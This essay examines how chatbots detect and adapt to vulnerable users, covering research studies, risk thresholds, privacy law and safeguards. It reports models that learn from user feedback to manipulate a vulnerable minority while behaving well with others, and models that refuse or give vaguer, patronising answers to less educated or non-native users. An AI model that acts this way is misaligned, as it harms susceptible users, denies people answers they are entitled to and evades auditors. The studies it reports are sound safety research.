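| Client's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Rating for this client |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, money questions | 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

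Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI's ratings against those of human experts. They find it somewhat reassuring that all three chatbots showed the same pattern, but one model rated all the answers, so any bias it had would probably affect all three sets of results. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact size of the drop means little.

The ratings also don't measure who is more likely to follow bad advice. The judge considered how likely harm was and how severe it would be, and someone with no savings will suffer more from a bad investment even if they are no easier to persuade than anyone else. The drop from 5 to 3 could therefore be due entirely to worse consequences.

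The researchers tested whether users could solve the problem themselves by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, based either on professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safe advice or on regular chatbot users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. With added facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the rating for a generic user.

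The models may have used the facts poorly, or five facts may have been too few. If five were too few, a chatbot could close some of the gap by asking for more. Before advising the man on the café, it could ask whether he has debts or other savings. Asking would give it better information than guessing from the hour and his writing style, and he could decline to answer.

In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when given information about a user's vulnerability. Their benchmark pairs 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, with 1,507 requests that the researchers considered harmful for that person but not for most people. In one example, a pregnant user asks an AI agent to buy beer. The researchers counted a reply as safe only if the model refused.

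The 18 models refused an average of 18.6 per cent of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8 per cent, while GPT-4o refused 31.9 per cent. The models did especially badly on risks to physical health (10.3 per cent) and mental health (16.7 per cent). These are old models, and newer ones may do much better, but the results show that a model given information about a user will not necessarily use it.

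Performance improved when the researchers split the task in two, first asking the model to list what it should avoid with this user and then to answer using that list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5 per cent, but the average across the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3 to 28.0 per cent, so how much the method helps depends heavily on the model.

The benchmark's definition of safety is too narrow for personal advice. It would count refusing to help a depressed person buy cocktail ingredients as a success, and answering a question while gently raising a concern as a failure. A chatbot could therefore score highly even if vulnerable people found it useless.

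The most direct test of adaptation is a simulation by Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (*AI Psychosis*, March 2026). They based the simulated users on posts by 1,166 people who wrote frequently in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. For each person, a language model read five posts and imitated the writer in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models.

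A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. With ordinary chatbots, the simulated users' scores tended to rise as the conversation went on. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the user's current score before each reply, scores fell by an average of 0.019 per turn instead of rising by 0.021, and the smaller models showed similar reversals. The chatbots had tended to elaborate on the user's ideas, but with the score they were more likely to ask neutral questions or offer support without agreeing.

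No real users took part, and a model that imitates a user may copy the chatbot's calmer tone. The score measures language rather than belief. It also covers more than delusions, since one of the communities was about excessive daydreaming. Two people labelled 100 posts by hand, and their labels matched the classifier's training labels 80 per cent of the time.

The simulation shows that a chatbot can respond usefully to a running estimate of a user's state, but it does not show that the estimate is necessary. Shimgekar and colleagues compared chatbots that received the score with chatbots that did not, but they did not report a comparison with chatbots told in every conversation to avoid endorsing strange beliefs. If that simpler instruction worked as well, there would be no need to score users.

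### How adaptation can do harm

A cautious chatbot may refuse to talk to the people who most need it. The woman in NPR's report had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, so a system that ended such conversations would have ended the only ones in which she was speaking openly. Giving a helpline number instead of discussing the subject may not help, since none of the people in Ajmani's survey of chatbot users in crisis reported calling one. Users who learn that certain words end a conversation may also stop using them, which would make people in danger harder to detect.

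The benchmark by In and colleagues gives some sense of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers gave the models 429 requests from the harmful set, but described the user as a healthy adult with no criminal record, for whom the requests should have been harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model, refused 30.5 per cent of them, while GPT-4o mini refused 8.2 per cent but caught only 7.4 per cent of the harmful requests. The benchmark did not include harmless requests from vulnerable users, so it cannot show how often a model that knows someone is depressed would refuse ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a train time.

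Adaptation can also be condescending. An adult who mentions a past breakdown may get simpler explanations and repeated suggestions to see a professional, even when asking about tax. OpenAI recognises this risk in its principle of not talking down to teenagers, but a model may talk down to users without being instructed to.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave three models factual questions with a short biography of the person asking. The models answered less accurately when the biography described someone who was less educated, spoke weaker English or was from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11 per cent of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Some of its refusals were patronising.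 Work by Vijjini and colleagues, cited by In and colleagues, also found that the safety and helpfulness of answers varied with the user's demographics.

The differences in these models' answers came from training, not from a policy of protecting anyone. The people who got worse answers were often those with the fewest other sources of information. A company that tells its model to adapt to vulnerable users needs to check that the new answers are as accurate as the old ones, because the model may adapt by becoming vaguer or less helpful.

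A more serious danger is that a model learns to exploit the people it identifies as vulnerable. Companies sometimes train models on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. If most users dislike manipulative replies but a few reward them, a model gets the highest total score by telling those few apart from everyone else and manipulating only them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from users simulated by language models. They found that even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to target them while behaving well with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce targeting, not that any company's chatbot does it. The incentive to manipulate users may still exist in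 practice, since Claude conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received above-average ratings.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this behaviour. If a model manipulates 2 per cent of users and an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, the chance that none involves a targeted user is 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). Even if one or two do, they may look like isolated mistakes. Auditors would have to test vulnerable user profiles separately, as Kempermann and colleagues recommend for safety testing in general.

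A chatbot's ability to recognise vulnerable users can protect or harm them, depending on what the company behind it rewards. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that others could use inferences like their delusion score to target vulnerable people with advertising.

### When to act on an uncertain estimate

A company rarely knows that a user is vulnerable, so it has to decide how likely vulnerability must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the user is vulnerable, B the benefit of adapting if they are, and C the cost of adapting if they are not. Adapting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

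p × B > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a more careful answer benefits a vulnerable user by 10 units and harms anyone else by 1 unit, through lost time and irritation. The chatbot should then give the careful answer when the probability that the user is vulnerable is above 1 / (10 + 1), or 9.1 per cent, even though more than nine in ten users at that threshold do not need it.

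The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, so it differs greatly between a gentle question and a lockout. The invented figures below illustrate this difference.

| Action | Benefit if right (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Better than doing nothing when p is above | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle check-in | 5 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.0% to 15.3% |
| More careful answer | 10 | 1 | 9.1% | 15.3% to 84.6% |
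| Lockout | 12 | 12 | 50% | Above 84.6% |

The last column matters because a company can usually choose between several responses, so a strong measure has to be better than the milder alternatives as well as doing nothing. At a probability of 60 per cent, a lockout is better than nothing, with an expected value of 2.4 units (0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12). But a careful answer is worth 5.6 units (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1), so the lockout is the wrong choice.

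The flags in the earlier example were correct 5.7 per cent of the time, which would be enough to justify a check-in but neither of the other responses.

The rule can also be used to infer how a company weighs these outcomes from the threshold it sets. A company that moves users to a teen version when it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that they are under 18 is acting as if misplacing an adult does about 43 per cent as much harm as protecting a minor does good (0.3 / 0.7). OpenAI's choice to use the teen version when it is unsure implies a fairly low threshold. That is easier to defend if adults can quickly get the standard version back, because this reduces C. A company that closes accounts should require much stronger evidence, and Anthropic's policy of confirming a user's age first is consistent with this.

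The formula requires values for B and C, but nobody has reliably measured either for a chatbot's responses to vulnerable users. Small harms can also add up. One check-in may do almost none, but a user with insomnia who gets the same question every night for a month may stop using the chatbot or start ignoring its expressions of concern. A user whom the system repeatedly misjudges is harmed each time, while others never notice.

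Some responses may harm the people they are meant to protect. If a chatbot is a suicidal person's only confidant, locking them out does harm, and no level of certainty that they are suicidal can justify it. Companies therefore need to test whether a response helps vulnerable people before they try to target it accurately.

### Safeguards for everyone

A company can avoid having to identify vulnerable users by improving the chatbot for everyone. Nobody is labelled, and people whom a detector would miss get the same protection. But a universal measure can also burden users who don't need it. OpenAI's limits on details of past attacks, for example, also affect historians and journalists who have good reasons to ask. If a measure does nothing for ordinary users, the burden on them has to be very small. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, and a measure brings that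 user 10 units of benefit. The measure is worthwhile only if it harms each of the other users by less than about 0.03 units (10 / 299).

Reducing sycophancy passes this test more easily because it also benefits ordinary users. The experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim gave little evidence that sycophancy works mainly on particular kinds of people, so protecting only users flagged as vulnerable would probably leave most of the problem unsolved.

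Changing the chatbot's tone would not be enough, since the trouble in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle came from the choice of examples, not praise. A less sycophantic chatbot would have to offer evidence against the user's view, for instance by asking the man how many cafés in his town have closed in the past few years. It could also go too far and give bad advice by contradicting users who are right.

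Sycophancy may also be commercially attractive if it keeps people coming back. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't tell whether it does this without knowing what it rewards in training. Removing the reward for manipulative replies would reduce the incentive to target susceptible users, whether or not the model can identify them.

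Chatbots can easily prompt users to check an answer, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. Linda Skitka's warning did not stop students from following a faulty aid, and visiting more websites did not reliably make Yazan's participants more accurate. A standard line telling users to verify important information would probably do little. A more specific prompt might work better, but this needs testing. For instance, the chatbot could tell the tenant in the earlier example which clause of her contract would change the answer about her deposit.

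Immediate feedback with small rewards helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a chatbot cannot tell someone straight away whether leaving a job or a partner was the right decision.

A universal measure can also harm a minority of users. Encouraging people to check is sensible for most, but it could reinforce the compulsion of the woman with OCD who keeps asking about the gas. If she has told the chatbot about her condition and treatment, it can take them into account without inferring anything.

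## What adaptation costs in privacy and equal treatment

A woman who tells a chatbot she has OCD so that it will stop reassuring her also gives the company that runs it a record of her diagnosis. She may consider that a fair exchange. She would have more reason to object if the company had inferred the diagnosis from forty questions about whether she had left the gas on, kept it for years or shared it with someone else.

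### Where the data goes

The table shows what usually happens to the data in each case, though practice varies between companies.

| Response | What the company collects or infers | How long it lasts | Who sees it | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within the conversation | The user's own words | As long as the company keeps the chat | Usually only software | The user can correct it in the next message |
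| Inference for one session | A score for age, distress or illness | Until the session ends, if the company discards it | Usually only software | Odd replies until the session ends |
| Lasting profile | A label or memories from many chats | Months or years | Software and staff with access | Later answers may change without the user knowing why |
| Identity or face check | A document or selfie, and an age | Days for the image, longer for the age | Often an outside company | An adult stays in a teen version |
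| Alert to a parent | Signs of serious danger | The parent's knowledge is permanent | Reviewers and the parent | Possible conflict at home |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Signs of possible suicide | The contact's knowledge is permanent | Reviewers and the contact | An awkward conversation |
| Report to the police | Signs of danger, and the user's identity | The police decide | Reviewers and the police | A needless visit, and perhaps a police record |

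A user can clear up a misunderstanding in a chat with one sentence, but nobody can undo a visit from the police.

Identity checks give another company access to users' personal data. OpenAI says that Persona, which runs the checks for ChatGPT, deletes a user's identity document or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits what OpenAI holds, but a breach at Persona could still expose images it hasn't yet deleted. A breach at an outside contractor may have exposed identity documents that Discord users had submitted for age checks.

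Alerts can reveal much less than a transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets users name an adult in advance as their contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no quotations from the chat. OpenAI promises that, under this feature, no person will review the case and no alert will be sent unless the user has first been warned. The short message protects privacy, but a sister who receives it cannot tell whether her brother was describing his own plans or a character in his novel.

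### When a guess is as sensitive as a diagnosis

An inferred illness can harm someone as much as a disclosed one because other people act on what they believe. An employer who sees "possible bipolar disorder" beside an applicant's name may reject him whether the label came from his doctor or from a classifier. The inference may be worse for him, since he never chose to share it and may not know it exists. It may also be false. If only 5.7 per cent of flags are right, as in the earlier example of screening for severe vulnerability, a company that stored every flag as a label would mislabel about 94 of every 100 people it flagged.

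People differ in how comfortable they are with a chatbot drawing inferences about them. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which covers questions about sexual and reproductive health, 13 participants were comfortable with it and six worried that the inferences would be wrong. One imagined asking about abortion out of curiosity and later becoming pregnant, and thought her old question could then be misread. Another described sharing an account with a partner, whose health information the chatbot then revealed.

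*A Conditional Companion* (2026) argues that people with mental health disorders leave far more sensitive records in chatbot conversations than in search histories. They describe their struggles to the chatbot company directly and in detail, whereas a search company has to infer a great deal about them.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about health and other "special categories", such as religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court has interpreted these categories broadly enough to include many inferences. In 2022 it applied the rule to online declarations of interests in Lithuania, because a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company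 wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers might be buying them for somebody else.

A label such as "70 per cent likely to have psychosis" would therefore very probably count as health data, although no court seems to have ruled on a label produced by a chatbot. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which the company would have to obtain before it made the estimate. Another exception covers vital interests, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it would fit an unconscious person better than a distressed user who is still typing.

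The GDPR does not treat age or loneliness in themselves as special categories of data, so companies have more freedom to estimate them. Companies still need a legal basis, and users can ask to see their data and have errors corrected. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account might count as such a decision, but giving a slightly more cautious answer probably would not.

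Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

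The ban applies if distortion is the aim or the effect. It could therefore cover a model that learned from user ratings to manipulate a vulnerable minority, as in the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, even if nobody at the company intended this. Its list of vulnerabilities includes disability, which can cover a long-term psychiatric condition, but the list may not cover a recent bereavement or ordinary loneliness. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, but it too applies only where significant harm is likely. Neither ban stops a company from detecting vulnerability to help users.

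### US state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Most of the laws cover chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, which may include general chatbots with memory as well as apps sold as companions. New York passed a second, stricter law in October.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties relevant here |
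|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | In force since November 2025 | Detect and address expressions of self-harm |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Maintain and publish a suicide and self-harm protocol, with extra rules for known minors |
| Hawaii | In force | Detect suicidal thoughts, using evidence-based methods |
| Connecticut | Sources disagree on the start date | Detect suicidal thoughts, and keep minors away from chatbots capable of listed harms |
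| New York, second law | Starts 1 January 2027 | Block 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Starts 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Check ages or protect everyone as a child |
| Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Start in 2027 | Detect suicidal thoughts, usually with extra rules for minors |

Tobey and his co-authors date Connecticut's law to 2027, while Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026. A federal executive order aimed at state AI laws exempts child safety protections, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, so it threatens the rules for minors less than those for adults.

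All twelve of the earlier laws require companies to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, so some inference about vulnerability is now a legal duty. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate repeated or severe signs. A system can detect a repeated sign only if it has kept some record of the earlier one, so a rule meant to protect users can also lead companies to keep their data for longer.

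Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) makes this conflict explicit. It turns off memory of past conversations for children by default, but lets companies keep using information needed for a child's safety. If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. If it notifies a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could help a family find out what happened, but a teenager who wants the record of her crisis erased won't be able to have it deleted during that time.

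The text also seems to repeal California's existing rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

New York's second law is stricter about memory. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using a minor's health information or other personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul, when she signed the bill, said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep such information. However, the text restricts using the information, not storing it. This restriction could prevent a chatbot from connecting a girl's mention of hopelessness on Monday with her question about painkillers on Thursday.

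The same law bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This might rule out even asking a teenager how she is sleeping. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

These laws will also affect adults. In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to users who have been confirmed as adults by an approved check. In California, a company that chooses not to check ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, including limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. It may lift those limits only for people it actually knows to be adults.

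### Whether people say less

Adaptation based on what people write will work less well if it makes them write less. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls and said how having each one would change their willingness to discuss anxiety, low mood or a relationship problem.

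Being able to delete conversations or accounts raised willingness the most, more than processing data only on the user's device or opting out of model training, which participants found harder to understand. Many participants still doubted that deleting a conversation would delete what the company had inferred from it. Extra login checks lowered willingness because they were an obstacle at a difficult moment, even though people recognised that the checks protected them. An age check might have the same effect on someone in distress, though the researchers did not test one.

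These answers describe what people expect to do, and people often disclose more than their stated worries suggest. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) measured behaviour by having a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic chosen partly because it was sensitive. One group sent their answers straight to the researchers, another could edit the transcript first, and a third could edit it with an AI tool that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording.

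People who used the tool shared significantly fewer identifying details, and their answers were no less relevant or clear. People who edited without help sometimes added new disclosures. Yet all three groups reported feeling similarly in control of their privacy. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence of being protected, and a company could reassure users without making them safer.

Neither experiment tested whether people will hide suicidal thoughts if a chatbot might tell somebody, which is the most important question here. There are good reasons to expect that they will. Speaking of Suicide (2025) describes a common fear that disclosure will bring the police and a forced stay in hospital. Nine women in the study of reproductive health questions worried about government access to their chats. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that users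 speak candidly partly because chatbot companies have generally not contacted the police. OpenAI's recent police referrals may make users less candid, although the company's announcement of them mainly concerned violence against others.

Some adolescents already hide suicidal thoughts from other people. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, found that 75 per cent of adolescent inpatients in their sample had disclosed suicidal thoughts to someone. The rate may be lower outside hospital, because disclosure can lead to admission. When Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, studied why adolescents stay silent, they required only the adolescent's own consent to take part. A parental alert, however, has to inform parents, so it may deter the teenagers who most want to keep their parents from knowing.

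A simple calculation shows how much silence an alert system can afford. If alerts raise the average benefit of each disclosure but make disclosures rarer, they do more good than harm as long as:

fall in disclosure < 1 − (benefit per disclosure without alerts / benefit with alerts)

Suppose a suicidal person who confides in a chatbot gains 2 units of benefit without alerts and 2.5 with them. Alerts then do net harm if they cause more than 20 per cent of people to stop confiding (1 − 2/2.5). If alerts raise the benefit to 5 units, the threshold is 60 per cent. These thresholds are lower if the people who stop confiding are those at greatest risk. There seem to be no published measurements of either the benefit of chatbot alerts or the fall in disclosure they cause.

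### Courts and advertisers

Deleting a chat does not always remove it. In 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended after a few months, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names offers limited protection, because Zaman and Garimella's model could infer many users' gender and country from chats that stated neither directly. A stored vulnerability label would add another sensitive record that a court could demand, for example in a child custody dispute.

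Advertising gives companies a reason to use such labels against the user's interests. A lender, for example, would pay well to reach people who are desperate and impulsive. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertising, but said it would exclude topics such as health and religion. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 and said it would keep them away from under-18s and from sensitive subjects such as mental health. A system has to recognise a subject to exclude it, so even a protective rule may require some inference. Such a rule can also miss indirect clues. For example, someone who chats about blackout curtains at four every morning reveals something about her sleep without mentioning her health.

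Adam's Law will ban companies from selling children's personal information or using personal details from their chats to target ads at them. Advertisers may still use a child's age, approximate location, device and any interest the child expresses in a product during the session, but not to build a profile.

### Duty of care, autonomy and equal treatment

The case for intervening is strongest when a company has good reason to believe that a particular person is in danger. Hochul cited a mother's letter about her 16-year-old son, who told a chatbot but not his parents that he intended to kill himself. Most people would blame a teacher who received that message and did nothing. A company should arguably bear some responsibility too, even though software received the message.

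However, a general duty to look for harm does not require a company to keep a file on each user. An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) condemned OpenAI for neglecting "systematic surveillance to identify adverse consequences". A company could do much of this surveillance by counting harmful replies across all conversations.

In the United States, therapists may have a duty to warn or protect people in danger, but otherwise they have a legal duty of confidentiality. A chatbot company that raises alarms as a therapist would, without promising similar confidentiality, takes on only part of the therapist's role. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), some of the 21 people who used chatbots for their mental health worried that a company could store or share their disclosures without the safeguards that bind licensed professionals.

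The autonomy objection is that competent adults have the right to take risks that others think foolish. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors and others to presume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence to the contrary, and an unwise choice is not enough evidence. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone may be unable to judge a complex investment but able to choose where to live. A chatbot that withholds financial information because a user once mentioned a breakdown would reverse the presumption of capacity on much weaker evidence than a doctor would need.

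Letting users choose protections in advance can reconcile care with autonomy. Users of Trusted Contact, for example, choose in advance whom it may notify. Similarly, a man with bipolar disorder could ask a chatbot, while he is well, to slow him down if he starts writing about large purchases at night. If he objects during an episode, he is objecting to his own earlier decision as well as the company's. He should still be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a delay, because he may also change his mind while well.

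Children have a weaker claim than adults to make risky choices alone, but they still have a claim to privacy, and a parent may be the source of the danger. Adam's Law permits a parental alert only if it does not risk serious harm to the child, but a company often can't judge that from a chat. Offering a direct line to a crisis service avoids that problem. Parents also differ over how much to supervise. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a federal bill on these grounds. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans but supports parental tools and safeguards against documented harms.

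Adaptation violates equal treatment if that means giving everyone the same answer. But if it means giving everyone similar protection, a single answer may fail people with debts or an illness, as the AI ratings by Kempermann and colleagues suggested. This second view is more persuasive when the adapted response adds something, such as a question or a warning, than when it withholds information that other users can have.

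Even a well-meant policy can distribute its mistakes unfairly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of native speakers and 6 per cent of non-native speakers, who make up a quarter of users. The overall false-alarm rate is only 3 per cent, but non-native speakers receive half of the false alarms. If flagged users get vaguer answers, the policy disadvantages a group that earlier models already served worse. Companies therefore need to measure errors separately for each group, which may require them to collect or estimate the traits that users want to keep private.

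### Safeguards

Keeping data for a shorter time reduces what a thief, court or advertiser can obtain. An earlier version of Adam's Law, as described by the California State Assembly, defined an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete chats within 48 hours, but the final law does not include it. One compromise would be to delete most chats and labels quickly and keep only the records of serious incidents, under separate access controls. Deletion has to cover what the system inferred from a chat as well as the chat itself, or a user who erases a conversation about self-harm may still be labeled suicidal.

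Processing messages on the user's device can keep the company from learning that a user has been labelled vulnerable. A phone could run a small classifier, detect a reference to suicide and display a helpline number without reporting the result. But most powerful chatbots run in data centres, so the company receives the message anyway and could make the same inference. Local processing therefore protects privacy much better when the whole chatbot runs on the phone. Even then, the phone would have to send out some data to involve a human reviewer.

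A rule that separates safety data from advertising is more useful if outsiders can check compliance. Otherwise, users have to trust the company's claim that the team choosing advertisements cannot see the scores the safety team uses. Adam's Law will require independent audits of compliance with its advertising limits, but the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

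People should also be able to see the labels applied to them. OpenAI lets people check whether it has added teen safeguards to their account, but a mental health label is harder to display. The words "possible psychosis" could frighten the user, or a partner who shares the account could see them. It would be kinder to describe the setting instead, for example by saying that the chatbot is taking extra care with medical questions, and to let users turn it off without having to prove that they are sane.

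Age checks can reveal much less than an identity document does. With a cryptographic age proof, a trusted body such as a bank or government office confirms someone's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. The phone can then prove to a chatbot company that it holds a valid credential for an adult, without revealing the person's name, date of birth or anything else. In a well-designed system, the issuer does not learn which services the person uses. A child could still pass the check with a parent's unlocked phone.

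California's proposed regulations would allow such proofs, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). For apps, the state will rely mainly on a signal from the phone's operating system that places the user in one of four age brackets. This signal also reveals little, but it is only as accurate as the age entered at account setup. New York will require companies to offer at least one age-check method that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Its chatbot law borrows age-check rules from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which the trade group NetChoice has challenged under the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The chatbot law has its own standard in case those rules are not in effect.

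Companies can also study vulnerability without learning which users are vulnerable. In a method called randomised response, each device reports whether a conversation contained signs of crisis but deliberately gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The company can then recover the overall rate:

true rate = (share reporting "yes" − 0.25) / 0.5

If one conversation in 300 involves a crisis, about 25.17 per cent of devices will report "yes". With a million reports, the company would estimate the crisis rate at about 0.33 per cent, give or take 0.17 percentage points. A "yes" from any one device would mean only about a 1 per cent chance that its user was in crisis, so the report would be nearly useless to an advertiser or a court. With enough reports, the company could detect that a new model had doubled the rate of harmful conversations. The method could therefore replace individual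 profiles for improving the chatbot, but not for responding to an emergency, because the company could not tell which users needed help.
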